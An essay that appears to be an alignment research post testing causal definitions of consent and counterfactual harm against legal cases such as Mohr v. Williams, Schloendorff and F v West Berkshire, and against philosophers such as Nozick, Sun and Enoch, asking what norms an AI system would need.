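One way to start on the mathematics is to imagine changing the patient's answer and seeing whether the surgeon still cuts. The following test is made up for illustration, and neither Critch nor Dalrymple proposes it. Let A be what the patient communicates, which is an event at her active boundary, and let X = 1 if the surgeon cuts. The operation passes if

1. the patient said yes to this operation, and
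2. P(X = 1 | do(A = no)) is close to 0.

The expression do(A = no) stands for an intervention that sets the patient's answer to "no". This intervention lowers the probability of an incision almost to zero with an ordinary surgeon, but does not change it with an attacker.

The relabelling argument rules out infiltration as a test, but it doesn't rule out this one. A causal arrow runs from the patient's answer to the surgeon's blade, and renaming the states can't create such an arrow in the attacker's case. The test also distinguishes several pairs of cases that come out the same when judged by survival and health: the organ thief and the transplant surgeon, the forced sterilisation and the vasectomy, and the murder and the lethal injection that a dying woman asked for.

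The observer also has to know which words express a refusal. An attacker might stab everyone who says "please don't" and spare everyone who says "please do", so that the victim's answer determines whether the attacker crosses the boundary. If the observer defined a refusal as whichever signal prevents the crossing, a victim who said "please don't" would count as having consented. The observer can learn what the words mean by watching how people talk, without deciding what is good for them.

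The first condition is needed for cases like one in Archard's *Informed Consent* (2008). Someone swabs a woman's mouth without her agreement, but doesn't hurt, harm, coerce or deceive her. Archard expects most people to say that she has been wronged. If the person would have stopped at her first objection, the second condition is met, so only her lack of agreement can explain the wrong.

The second condition is harder to defend. Suppose a patient gladly agrees to an operation, not knowing that the surgeon would have operated even if she had refused. The operation fails the test, although she got exactly what she agreed to. It seems more accurate to say that the surgeon was prepared to wrong her but didn't. The designer of an AI system still has a good reason to keep the condition, because a machine that would ignore a refusal is dangerous even when everyone consents.

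### The wrong ear and the forbidden operation

Courts have long treated similar cases as *battery*, the legal wrong of touching someone without authority. According to Open Casebook's *Assault and Battery*, the word originally meant inflicting a physical injury, but by the eighteenth century English law no longer required one. Chief Justice Holt ruled that the least touch in anger was a battery, while gently brushing against someone in a narrow passage was not.

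In *Mohr v. Williams* (Minnesota Supreme Court, 1905), Judge Brown considered an operation on an ear that the patient had not agreed to have treated. She had agreed to let a specialist remove a polyp and some diseased bone from her right ear. Once she was unconscious, he examined her left ear properly for the first time and found it in a worse state. Her family doctor, who was there to calm her nerves, confirmed the diagnosis and made no objection. The specialist operated on the left ear instead. The patient said the operation had badly damaged her hearing, but Brown thought the evidence showed that it was skilful and generally beneficial.

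The jury awarded her $14,322.50. The trial judge found this excessive and ordered a new trial. The Supreme Court agreed but refused to dismiss her claim. Brown held that a patient authorises an operation "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". If she had not consented and nothing else justified going ahead, the operation was a battery, even without negligence or ill will. The benefit to her would affect only the damages.

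The specialist would presumably have left the ear alone if she had told him to beforehand, so the second condition of the refusal test probably holds, and her claim depends on the first. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes a more drastic case from the legal scholar Sheley. A patient expected a biopsy of a lump in her breast, but the doctor found that the lump was malignant and removed the breast. Sheley argues that the patient suffered a real injury even if removing the breast was the right medical decision.

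Mary Schloendorff, by her own account, refused an operation. She went into the New York Hospital in 1908 with a stomach complaint, and doctors found a lump that they said they could identify only by examining her under ether. She agreed to the examination but told the house physician that there must be no operation. She repeated this to a nurse at midnight and to the doctor who gave her the ether the next day. While she was unconscious, a surgeon removed a tumour. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost some of her fingers.

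In *Schloendorff v Society of N.Y. Hosp* (1914), a patient said that a surgeon had operated on her against her orders. The doctors and many of the nurses contradicted her, but for procedural reasons the New York Court of Appeals had to assume that her story was true. Judge Cardozo wrote that the wrong she described was trespass and not merely negligence, because every sane adult has a right to "determine what shall be done with his own body". She still lost, because she had sued the hospital and Cardozo held that the surgeons were not its servants. He also thought the night nurse had no reason to suspect that an eminent surgeon planned to operate against a patient's orders.

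Schloendorff refused the operation, but her refusal didn't stop the surgeon. Some of the people who heard it were in no position to act on it. A machine that enforced the refusal test would have to check every step between the patient's refusal and the surgeon's action. Both courts also made an exception for unconscious patients who need urgent treatment because, like the drowning swimmer, they can't consent or refuse.

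### What makes a yes valid

Cardozo required only that the patient give permission before treatment started, which is all consent historically meant, according to LSU Law's *Defining Consent*. Modern accounts of *valid consent* usually add that the patient must be informed, agree voluntarily and have the capacity to decide. The refusal test includes none of these requirements, as two further patients show.

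One patient agrees to have her appendix out after the surgeon conceals a one-in-ten chance that she will die. Another agrees to give up a kidney because a criminal has threatened to shoot his daughter if he refuses.

| Case | Said yes to this act? | Would a no have stopped the cut? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surgery | Yes | Yes |
| Stabbing | No | No |
| The wrong ear | No | Probably |
| Schloendorff, by her account | No | No |
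| The concealed risk | Yes | Yes |
| The threatened donor | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are the same as the first, so the test passes both operations.

We can fix the first problem, deception, with another intervention, this time on the passive boundary. We set what the patient hears to the truth and ask whether she would still have consented. If she would have agreed with probability 0.95 when the surgeon hid the risk but only 0.2 if he had disclosed it, the deception explains most of her consent. The same test applies to a poisoned dinner, which a guest eats willingly but would refuse if he knew about the poison.

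But it doesn't determine which truths count. The patient might also have refused if she had known that her surgeon was getting divorced, or if she had watched a film of the operation. Nobody can disclose everything, and these facts are all alike in a causal model, since each would have changed her answer. Somebody has to decide which facts a patient is entitled to know. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, observes that the standard rises with the stakes, so a surgeon owes a patient more information than a hairdresser owes a customer. The law also distinguishes between omissions. According to *Failure of medical advice* (2018), a doctor's failure to inform can undermine the consent itself, which makes the treatment a battery, or breach a duty to advise, which is negligence.

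For the threatened donor, we can ask what harm would follow if he refused and who would cause it. If he refuses, the criminal shoots his daughter, who would have been safe if the criminal had stayed away. A cancer patient who refuses surgery may die too, but from a disease that the surgeon didn't cause. This causal comparison correctly distinguishes the two cases.

A causal account of consent fails when the pressure consists of withholding help. Suppose a doctor will treat a man's sick daughter only if the man gives up a kidney. Compared with a world without the doctor, this is an offer that improves the father's position. If the doctor already owes the girl treatment, it is a threat. The right description depends on the doctor's duties, which a causal diagram doesn't contain.

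Part of capacity can also be measured, by varying the proposal and seeing whether the person's answer changes. A delirious man might agree to an operation and also to jumping off a roof. If he would agree to anything, we can't learn from his answer what he is willing to undergo. Most people's answers depend on some facts and not on others, and the observer has to decide which facts ought to matter. The singer with the throat tumour refuses surgery whether her chance of survival is 60% or 95%. She seems unresponsive to reasons unless the observer also checks whether she would accept an operation that spared her voice. A bright eight-year-old may respond to as many facts as some adults do. Cardozo's rule still excludes the child by age, although her decision-making need not change on the day she legally becomes an adult.

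So each of the three conditions has a causal part and needs a norm. The norms are fairly modest. Listing the facts that surgeons must disclose requires specifying much less about human values than ranking every outcome an operation could have. The causal parts are only as reliable as the model of how the patient would have answered. They also take her decision rule as given, so they don't rule out a surgeon who first drugs her into agreeing.

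### Viruses and nutrients

A commenter on LessWrong asked whether a virus violates a cell's boundary. The commenter pointed out that cells generally let viruses in, rather than viruses breaking through the membrane. But cells also let in nutrients, and the commenter couldn't see how to distinguish the two cases without referring to preferences.

The refusal test also fails to distinguish a virus from a nutrient. Many viruses attach to a receptor on the cell's surface, and the cell then draws them in. If we block that receptor, the virus stays out, just as a nutrient stays out if we block its receptor. So in both cases the cell opened when it could have remained closed.

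Asking what a fully informed cell would have done doesn't help much, because the question may have no answer. A person who learns that the soup contains poison stops eating it, but a cell has no general ability to take in a warning and act on it.

Critch's definition of a living system requires the system's decisions to preserve, more or less, the decision rule that produced them. A cell that absorbs sugar still follows the same rule afterward, but a cell that admits a virus may soon make viruses until it bursts. An observer can detect whether the rule has been preserved without knowing what the cell prefers.

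It is hard to define a violation as a change to an agent's decision rule, because harmless crossings can change the rule too. In Critch's example of a non-violent crossing, Alex and Bailey exchange DNA, which partly determines how each of them behaves. If any lasting change to the rule counted as a violation, this exchange would be one. If only destroying the rule counts, the test is again whether the boundary dissolves, and a virus that lives quietly in a cell for years would not be a violation.

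For people, it may be better to ignore the cell's decision. Gene therapy often delivers new genes inside a modified virus, which enters the patient's cells much as a harmful virus would. The cells can't distinguish the two, but the patient can agree to the treatment. Relying on that agreement requires us to decide that the patient's boundary counts and the cell's doesn't, as we also do when a doctor prescribes penicillin.

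### Wrongs that do no harm

If permission decides whether an act is wrong, some acts are wrong even though they hurt nobody. Arthur Ripstein, a legal philosopher, gives the example of a stranger who enters an empty house, naps in the owner's bed, damages nothing and leaves without the owner finding out. The nap doesn't affect the owner's health, survival or later options. Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* argues that John Stuart Mill's harm principle, on which the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others, misses a class of familiar wrongs. He proposes replacing it with a "sovereignty principle" based on each person's independence.

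Ripstein, in *Authority and Coercion*, takes this idea of independence from Kant. A person is free when he is not subject to another person's choice. A slave with a benevolent master may have a wide range of options, but he is unfree because he has them only at the master's discretion. A measure of empowerment could easily rate this slave above a free man who is poor.

The slave is a problem for the refusal test too. If the master is kind enough to stop whenever the slave objects, everything the slave agrees to will pass the test. We could require that a refusal work regardless of what the other party wants, but no patient has that much physical control over a surgeon. The patient does have a right that courts will enforce, which the slave lacks. Enforcement has causes and effects, but the right also specifies what the court should enforce.

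Douglas (2025), in *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?*, tries to specify which acts infringe a person's right against bodily interference. An act can infringe this right without touching or harming the person. Someone who sucks the oxygen out of a sleeping friend's room without going in interferes with the friend's body, even if the friend had far too much oxygen in his blood and is better off afterwards. A doctor who secretly injects a patient with a perfectly safe vaccine also infringes the right, though perhaps with sufficient justification.

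But counting every bodily change would include too much. Waving a hand near someone's arm makes the hairs quiver, and a truthful warning that a lion is loose sends the listener's stress hormones up. Douglas's minimal account therefore says that A trespasses on B's body if and only if

- A touches B's body, or significantly alters its state by non-psychological means, and
- B has a right against this and has neither waived it, for example by valid consent, nor forfeited it, for example by doing wrong.

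The first clause is close to Critch's distinction between influence that comes through perception and influence that gets in some other way, and it has a similar problem. In one of Douglas's cases, lights flashing on a sleeping guest's closed eyelids cause a small seizure that makes his foot twitch. The influence enters through the eyes, yet it seems no better than moving the foot with a magnet. Douglas considers also counting changes that the person can't easily resist, but that would probably make the warning about the lion wrong. Counting changes that bypass the person's response to reasons might make it wrong to wear perfume on a date. He leaves the dilemma open.

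Douglas doesn't try to derive the second clause from the first. The second clause relies on valid consent, so it also depends on whatever norms determine which facts a patient must know and what counts as a threat.

Consent therefore tests whether someone has wronged a person, not whether they have harmed her. A patient can freely agree to a useless operation, and it will pass the refusal test. Dalrymple allows for this by listing disrespect for autonomy and harm as separate things to forbid. As Holt saw, the test also needs a threshold for trivial contact, or a machine that applied it strictly would stop people from boarding a crowded bus. A draft by the American Law Institute (2015) accepts that some contact without consent is too slight to offend a reasonable sense of dignity, but it puts surgery that exceeds the patient's consent in a different category.

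### Paying afterwards

Almost fifty years before the boundaries researchers, and in very similar terms, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why we shouldn't allow an unwanted crossing, with compensation, if it leaves the person no worse off. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines a line around each person in "moral space" and writes that "voluntary consent opens the border for crossings". The line marks the person's rights, so it is moral by definition, unlike a Markov blanket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives the example of boxers, who by agreeing to a match each waive the right not to be punched on the nose.

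Nozick objects to taking first and paying afterwards partly because he sees no reason why one side should always get the whole gain from an exchange. Suppose someone would pay up to $100,000 for a kidney, and its owner would accept no less than $20,000. If the buyer may take the kidney and pay full compensation, the owner gets $20,000 and is exactly as well off as before, while the buyer gains $80,000. If they had to bargain first, the owner might get a good share of that gain. Nozick adds that the best way to find out what price they would have agreed on is to let them negotiate.

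The best argument for using consent in place of a theory of value may be that an outsider can check for consent knowing only what the kidney's owner said. Working out full compensation would require knowing how much the kidney matters to him. With consent, the owner does that weighing himself, and he usually knows more about his own life than anyone else does.

Nozick's other objection is about fear. A man who hears that a neighbour got $2,000 for a broken arm might think the neighbour lucky. If someone told him that his own arm might be broken next month for the same sum, he would spend the month afraid. Under a system that allowed this, even people who were never attacked would be afraid, and nobody would compensate them for it. This is a good reason to forbid assault, but it depends on how people happen to react. Nozick wonders whether people who grew up among random assaults would learn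 to tolerate the risk.

Consent to being killed is a hard case for the view that consent opens an agent's boundary. Nozick holds that people may permit anything to be done to themselves unless they have obligations to a third party. John Locke, from whom Nozick takes much of his theory, denied that anyone could authorise their own killing. The refusal test gives the same result as Nozick's view, because it treats a requested lethal injection like any other requested intervention. To reach Locke's conclusion, we would have to add a list of rights that nobody can waive.

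In another case, a rich enemy buys all the land around a man's house, so the man can't leave without trespassing. This resembles Dalrymple's example of pouring concrete around a house, except that other people's boundaries take the place of the concrete. The enemy never crosses the man's boundary, so he never needs the man's consent. Nozick deals with this problem through a separate limit on what people may acquire, which suggests that a rule about consent won't protect people unless something else guarantees them room to move.

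### Taking back a yes

The refusal test leaves open when the patient must be able to refuse. Sun discusses a woman called Jessica who went canyon swinging with her boyfriend. Beforehand she told him to push her if she couldn't make herself jump. At the edge she was terrified and repeatedly told him not to push her. He pushed her, and afterwards she was glad.

If we imagine a no at the time of the original agreement, the push probably passes the test, since the boyfriend would have had no instruction to follow. If we imagine one at the edge, it fails, because Jessica did say no and it made no difference. Sun argues that only the second moment counts. She holds that consent to what others do to our bodies must always be revocable, so the boyfriend wronged Jessica even though she had asked for the push and was later pleased with it. This means the refusal test requires a no to work at every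 moment until the act is over.

One of her arguments is that nobody can know enough about their future self to give irrevocable consent. Jessica could have watched dozens of videos of canyon swinging without learning how she would feel on the edge. Jessica's earlier consent is still valid until she withdraws it, which is presumably why a surgeon may carry on while a consenting patient is under anaesthetic.

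Her other argument is about *bodily integrity*, by which she means the body's role as the point where a person's experience meets the rest of the world. A terrified person may be too upset to make an autonomous choice, but she still experiences what happens to her body. The philosopher Tom Dougherty has argued that a surgeon may ignore a patient who agreed to an operation without anaesthetic and then, overcome by pain and fear, begs him to stop. Sun thinks continuing the operation would be a violation. She holds that the standard for giving consent should be high and the standard for withdrawing it low, because wrongly touching someone is usually worse than wrongly leaving them alone.

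That asymmetry is persuasive in Jessica's case, since she loses only a thrill if her boyfriend holds back, but less so in the case of the patient, who may die if the surgeon stops. It also means that the refusal test can't use a single threshold for capacity, because a person too frightened to give valid consent can still validly refuse.

Being glad afterwards doesn't help the boyfriend, and Sun makes the same point with a surgeon. A man with a broken nose agrees to have it repaired but clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, improves its appearance anyway, and the man loves it. Sun says the surgeon seriously wronged him. This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes an AI system could replace consent with accurate predictions of gratitude.

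Sun accepts that respect for a refusal can be outweighed, as when a family commits a suicidal relative to hospital against the relative's will. But she thinks the family still infringes something that matters, and that their guilt is a fitting response. Guilt is weak evidence of a wrong, since people also feel guilty about accidents they couldn't have prevented. But her view fits the case of a patient who is awake during an operation and shouts "stop" while an artery is open. The surgeon has to keep touching her until he has closed it. He would fail the refusal test, whereas Sun could say that he did the right thing and still owes the patient an apology.

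## Rescue and treatment of people who cannot be asked

Unlike a patient who shouts "stop" at her surgeon, a man whose heart has stopped can't say what he wants. Suppose he collapses in the street, and a passer-by gives him chest compressions and breaks three of his ribs. The compressions cross his boundary and injure him, and he hasn't agreed to them, so they fail the refusal test. Yet most people approve of what the passer-by did, and they would still approve if the man died.

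### Broken ribs and counterfactual harm

The obvious explanation is that the man would have died without help, and broken ribs are much better than death. Many philosophers define harm by a comparison of this kind, so that an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the idea into a formula:

harm = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

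Here y is what actually happened to the person, and y\* is something that might have happened if the agent had taken a *default action* instead. U is the person's utility, which measures how good an outcome is by their own preferences. P(y\*) is the probability of y\* given everything that did happen. Taking the maximum with zero means that only histories in which the person would have done better count as harm. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit.

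Suppose the man values being unhurt at 1, being alive with broken ribs at 0.9 and being dead at 0. If he would certainly have died without help, a successful resuscitation has a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.9. If he had only fainted, the same compressions would have a harm of 0.1 and no benefit. The formula also works for the ward where a doctor gives the two-sided drug to the ill half and a poisoner gives it to the well half. Compared with leaving the patients alone, each of the doctor's injections is a benefit and each of the poisoner's is a harm.

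Richens and colleagues' main example concerns a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, so survival rates don't distinguish them. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have recovered on their own, so its expected harm is 0.1. This harm is offset by a larger benefit, since treatment 2 saves 40% of all patients from death, compared with 30% for treatment 1.

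Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. They give a machine the same preference by subtracting λ times the harm from the utility it maximises. Any λ above 0 makes treatment 1 the better choice.

A clinical trial alone would not reveal the difference. If 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive, the treatment's expected harm could be anything from 0 to 0.2, because nobody can observe whether a patient who died after treatment would have survived without it. The observer also needs a causal model of how the treatment works.

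### Harm that prevents something worse

A plain comparison with what would have happened has a well-known fault. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack made him no worse off, but it seems absurd to deny that it harmed him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use this example to argue for a different definition. An act harms a person if

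1. the person ends up with a utility below some *default utility*, and
2. the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To check the second condition, we change the act while holding some other facts as they actually were. The cannonball in fact killed nobody. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

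Beckers and colleagues add a third condition for *strict harm*, that the alternative would not actually have left the person worse off. In their example, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car. The swerve injures the passenger, Bob, but the collision would have injured him much more severely. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him. The manufacturer can then argue that the harm was justified.

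The broken ribs fit the same pattern. If we hold fixed that the man's heart did not kill him and remove the compressions, he is alive with his ribs intact. So the passer-by harmed him, but not strictly, since without the compressions he would actually have died. This seems more accurate than counting the harm as zero, because a doctor will have to treat the ribs.

Holding facts fixed can also lead us to conclude that someone was harmed when there seems to be no harm. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays where he is and the soldier dies. The officer could not have saved him. But the first sharpshooter did not fire, and if we hold that fixed and imagine a rescue, the soldier survives.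 By Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer therefore harmed him.

Richens and colleagues instead distinguish the *total harm* of an act from the *direct harm*, which leaves out the act's effects through certain causal routes, such as what it leads other people to do. They use two stories to show why they need both. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, a torturer is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop it, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Apart from the labels, the stories have the same causal model and the same three utilities, so in both the direct harm is 1 and the total harm is 0. Richens and colleagues think the direct harm matters for the thief and the total harm for Alice, because Alice fired to prevent the torture.

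This extends the relabelling argument to models that already include utilities. The model gives both numbers for both stories, and someone must choose which to use. Richens and colleagues choose based on Alice's reason for acting, which no measure of flows and causes includes.

### Choosing the default

Both definitions require a utility function. The definition by Richens and colleagues also requires a default action, and the one by Beckers and colleagues requires a default utility. Neither group offers a general method for choosing the default, and both regard the freedom to choose it as an advantage.

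The choice of default matters most when somebody fails to help. If Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs but keeps them, he has not harmed Robin, although Robin would have been better off with them. Beckers and colleagues get this result by taking Robin having no clubs as the default. If Batman were a professional golfer who had bought his caddy Robin a set every season, they would take Robin receiving clubs as the default, and Batman would have harmed him by keeping them. Similarly, they count leaving a waiter no tip as a harm in the United States, but not in a European country where nobody expects tips. They think disagreements about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain are also disagreements about the default.

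Suppose a patient with the disease from the earlier example gets no treatment and dies. A doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1 did nothing, and so did a bystander who happened to have the drug. The doctor's omission has a harm of 0.6 when measured against giving treatment 1, because the drug would have had a 60% chance of curing this patient. The bystander's omission has a harm of 0 because it is measured against doing nothing. The omissions had the same effect on the patient, so the difference comes entirely from the default. Richens and colleagues give similar cases, and add that the bystander's failure to help may still be reprehensible.

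A default utility works less well here. If the default is that the patient lives, both the doctor and the bystander harmed him. If the default is that he dies, neither harmed him, but a murderer who got to him first would not have harmed him either. Using different defaults for the doctor and the bystander would fix this, but the only reason to do so is that the doctor had a duty to treat him.

Measuring harm against a default action is awkward when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. Beckers and colleagues object that if following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero, because the doctor did exactly that. Richens and colleagues reply that the drug should be compared with no treatment in this case. That is sensible, but it means the default is treatment when we ask whether a doctor neglected someone and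 no treatment when we ask whether a drug hurt them.

Lakin has suggested that boundaries could supply the defaults. He assumes that relying on forcing people to do things they haven't agreed to is unworkable, so by default people mind their own business, and a limited number of agreements add duties. For example, a doctor agrees to treat a patient, and the patient agrees to pay. Where the law requires people to rescue strangers, Lakin says everyone "agrees" to this by living in the society.

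This gives the right answers for the bystander and for a doctor whose patient has made an appointment. It works less well for an unconscious patient, who has agreed to nothing, or for a newborn baby, whose parents harm it if they don't feed it. Lakin could say that the doctor and the parents have an agreement with society. But if living in a country counts as agreeing to its laws, the residents of a country that sterilises prisoners by force have agreed to that too. Lakin needs a way to tell which laws can bind people in this way, and a Markov blanket doesn't provide one.

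Under his default, the passer-by also has no permission to break anyone's ribs. The default explains why people who walk past have done no harm, but someone who strictly minded their own business would also have walked past.

### Necessity and emergency

A passer-by who treats an unconscious person needs a legal justification. The Cormac Trust's *The legal status of those who attempt resuscitation* (2006) warns that resuscitating an unconscious person could clearly be a battery, since the person can't consent. Doctors and nurses who treat such patients have two main defences, *implied consent* (the patient would have agreed if conscious) and *necessity* (the treatment is in the patient's best interests). These can conflict, because people sometimes refuse what would be good for them.

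The word "consent" can be misleading here. A draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, prepared for the institute's 2019 meeting, lists the emergency doctrine separately from actual, apparent and presumed consent. It advises courts to stop using consent "implied in law", because some courts have used it against people who had objected. The draft recommends that a court name the justification if it thinks an act was justified despite an objection.

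In *F v West Berkshire Health Authority* (1989), the House of Lords chose necessity as the legal justification for treating adults who cannot consent. F was a woman of 36 with the general mental capacity of a child of four or five. She lived in a mental hospital and had voluntarily entered a sexual relationship with another patient. Her doctors thought that a pregnancy would be disastrous for her mental health and that other contraceptives were unsuitable, so they proposed to sterilise her. F could not consent, and no court had the power to consent for her.

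The lawyer opposing the application argued that nobody could lawfully treat such a patient at all. Lord Goff found this startling, since people must have been caring for patients like F for centuries. His example of lawful intervention was a man who drags someone out of the path of an oncoming vehicle. He set two conditions for acting without consent. There must be a need to act when communicating with the person is not practicable, and the act must be what a reasonable person would do in the best interests of the person being helped. A surgeon may therefore amputate the leg of an unconscious passenger to free him from a wrecked train.

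Lord Goff also said that nobody may intervene if someone more suitable is available and willing, or against the known wishes of a person who can form them rationally. If a patient is only temporarily unconscious, the surgeon should do no more than he reasonably must before the patient wakes. Lord Goff left open what a surgeon should do on finding a second condition during an operation, which is close to the problem of the wrong ear.

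The first condition is mostly a matter of fact, which an observer could check by seeing whether the patient can receive and answer questions. The second requires a judgement about what is good for someone else. When a patient's heart has stopped, that judgement is so easy that it is hard to notice. It was much harder in the case of F, whose sterilisation the House of Lords allowed. Lord Brandon held that an operation is in a patient's best interests only if it aims to save her life, to improve her physical or mental health, or to keep it from getting worse. On Boorse's theory, sterilising F would give her a disease. Lord Brandon also called the right to bear children fundamental, and strongly advised doctors to go to court before any such operation. Lord Griffiths would have made it unlawful to operate without the court's approval.

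Lord Brandon's account of duties helps with the case of a doctor who does nothing. Once a casualty department receives an unconscious patient, it takes on that patient's care, and its doctors have a duty to treat. This duty resembles Lakin's idea of an added obligation, but the hospital takes it on without the patient's agreement.

LSU Law's *The Emergency Exception* limits the American doctrine to emergencies and says that chronically incompetent patients should have a legal guardian. It bases the doctrine on the premise that a reasonable person would not want to go without necessary care just because they were too incapacitated to consent. The English principle is broader. Lord Goff described it as "one of necessity, not of emergency", because a patient left speechless by a stroke also needs someone to dress her and put her to bed.

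The Massachusetts case of *Shine v. Vega* (1999) tested whether an emergency can override a refusal. Catherine Shine, who was 29, had a severe asthma attack in 1990 and went to hospital on the condition that she receive only oxygen. A doctor decided she needed a breathing tube. She refused and ran for the exit with her sister. A physician and a security guard caught them, the doctor had her strapped down, and about 45 minutes later the staff began inserting the tube. She went home the next day. Two years later she had another attack, refused to go to a hospital, and died after losing consciousness. Her father sued, claiming the earlier treatment had left her terrified of hospitals.

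The trial judge told the jury that patients have no right to refuse treatment in a life-threatening emergency. The state's highest court held that this was wrong and ordered a new trial. The emergency exception applies only if the patient can't consent and there is no time to get consent from a family member. Catherine's sister was in the building, and her father had spoken to the hospital by telephone. If he was right about the cause of her death, the case also shows the risk of judging a forced treatment by whether the patient leaves the hospital alive.

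Courts sometimes apply the exception to patients who resist. LSU Law's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply?* describes a 1993 Rhode Island case in which staff restrained and sedated a patient before a procedure. The state's supreme court found that the exception covered it. LSU Law connects this with the practice of examining patients too drunk to consent. So whether a struggling patient has legally refused depends on their capacity to decide.

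### Refusals made in advance

Some people refuse treatment before they lose consciousness. According to LSU Law's *Refusal of Care*, a doctor who disagrees may not wait until the patient passes out and then treat them. That would be battery, and the emergency exception would not excuse it. The refusal test gives the same result if a refusal stands until the patient withdraws it. But an unconscious patient can't withdraw a refusal, and doctors may not know whether it was genuine.

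In 2017 an unconscious man of 70 arrived at a Miami hospital with "Do Not Resuscitate" tattooed across his chest. The word "not" was underlined, and below the words was what looked like his signature. The AP reported that doctors kept him alive while they consulted an ethics team, which decided that the tattoo reflected his wishes. According to WGBH's *When a tattoo means life or death literally* (2018), Kenneth Goodman, who advised the doctors, reasoned that an official form may be out of date because its signer forgot about it, while a man regularly sees a tattoo on his own chest. He also argued that if doctors accept a paper form even though the patient might have changed his mind, they should accept a tattoo. The man died that night without CPR. Social workers later found that he had filed an official do-not-resuscitate form with the state.

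The doctors drew criticism from both sides. *More on an Unconscious Patient with a DNR Tattoo* (Blumenthal, Beamer and colleagues, 2018) found it "most troubling" that the team had first planned to override such a prominent wish. ACEP Now's *Do Not Resuscitate Tattoos Are They Valid* (2018) took the opposite view and called the ethics team's recommendation questionable.

The form showed that Goodman had guessed correctly, but the doctors had to decide without it. Resuscitating a man who meant what his tattoo said wrongs him, though he can refuse further treatment if he wakes. Letting a man die who had changed his mind, or had got the tattoo as a joke, can't be undone. If we treat wrongly letting him die as nine times as bad as wrongly resuscitating him, doctors should obey the tattoo only when they are more than 90% sure that it is sincere. Doctors can't determine that ratio by examining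 the man or his tattoo, and a doctor who thought the two mistakes equally bad would obey at anything over 50%.

### What the person would have said

Most unconscious patients have left no instructions. In their case people often say that the patient *would* have consented, and philosophers call this *hypothetical consent*. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, begins with a woman who needs a blood transfusion to survive. The reasoning in such a case has three premises:

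1. She would agree to the transfusion if she were conscious.
2. The doctors have good enough evidence of this.
3. If someone can't be asked, the fact that they would agree makes it permissible to go ahead.

Another of Enoch's examples is loosely based on one by John Stuart Mill, though as far as Enoch knows, Mill did not appeal to hypothetical consent. A man is about to cross a bridge, not knowing that it is unstable, and a stranger who doesn't speak his language grabs him. The man objects, and his objection makes no difference, so the stranger fails the refusal test. But the man would surely have agreed if he had known the bridge was unstable. The same reasoning separates the lifeguard from the kidnapper, since the unconscious swimmer would want to be pulled from the sea, but the drugged victim would not want to be in the van.

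The first premise depends on how we specify its "if" clause. For the man at the bridge, we change only what he hears, as in the earlier test for deception. No message reaches an unconscious patient, so we have to imagine her with different viscera, which we can do in many ways. She might be calm and rested, as she was that morning, or awake and in the pain that her injuries would cause. She might refuse an amputation in one state and beg for it in the other. A causal model can predict her answer in each state, but it can't determine which answer counts.

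As for the second premise, doctors often know nothing about the patient and have to rely on what most people want. Suppose 98% of people would accept a transfusion and 2% would refuse. Doctors who transfuse every unidentified patient will then give 2% of them blood they would have refused. If they find a card in the patient's bag that refuses blood, they should stop relying on the general figure. The reference class problem that troubled Boorse and Dalrymple seems to arise here too, but it is less serious because there is a fact about what this patient would say, at least once we have specified the hypothetical situation in which they are asked, and narrower classes help doctors predict it.

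### Whether hypothetical consent does any work

The third premise is the most controversial. One objection is that hypothetical consent is not consent. On this view, consent gives permission because someone exercises a power, and a person who would have exercised it has not done so.

A different objection allows that the patient's imagined answer tells us something, but denies that the answer is what justifies the treatment. She would agree because she wants to live, is afraid of death and cares about her family and her work. Those seem to be good enough reasons to give her the blood, whatever she would have said. Enoch sets this out as the *Transitivity Argument*:

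1. The treatment is permissible in virtue of hypothetical consent.
2. The patient would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons.
3. If A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the treatment is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch accepts everything up to step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. When a biologist explains an effect that any soluble substance would have, solubility is the best explanation, even though some particular structure underlies it. Similarly, one patient might accept a transfusion because she fears death, another because she feels a duty to her family, and a third because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't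 need to know which reason applies. Any of them would do, because each would lead the patient to consent.

The reply works best when we ask what someone would accept if they were awake or knew the facts. Enoch thinks it is weaker when we ask what they would accept if they were rational, because that may already be a question about which reasons are good. An AI system that gave people whatever they would want "if they were rational" could impose almost anything by changing its definition of "rational".

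In another of Enoch's examples, an unconscious woman needs a transfusion but would refuse it if asked, because she is a Christian Scientist with a deep religious commitment against it. Even if surviving would be just as good for her as for the first patient, the two cases still differ morally, though Enoch isn't sure the difference is large enough to forbid the transfusion. If he is right, hypothetical consent is more than indirect evidence of what is good for someone.

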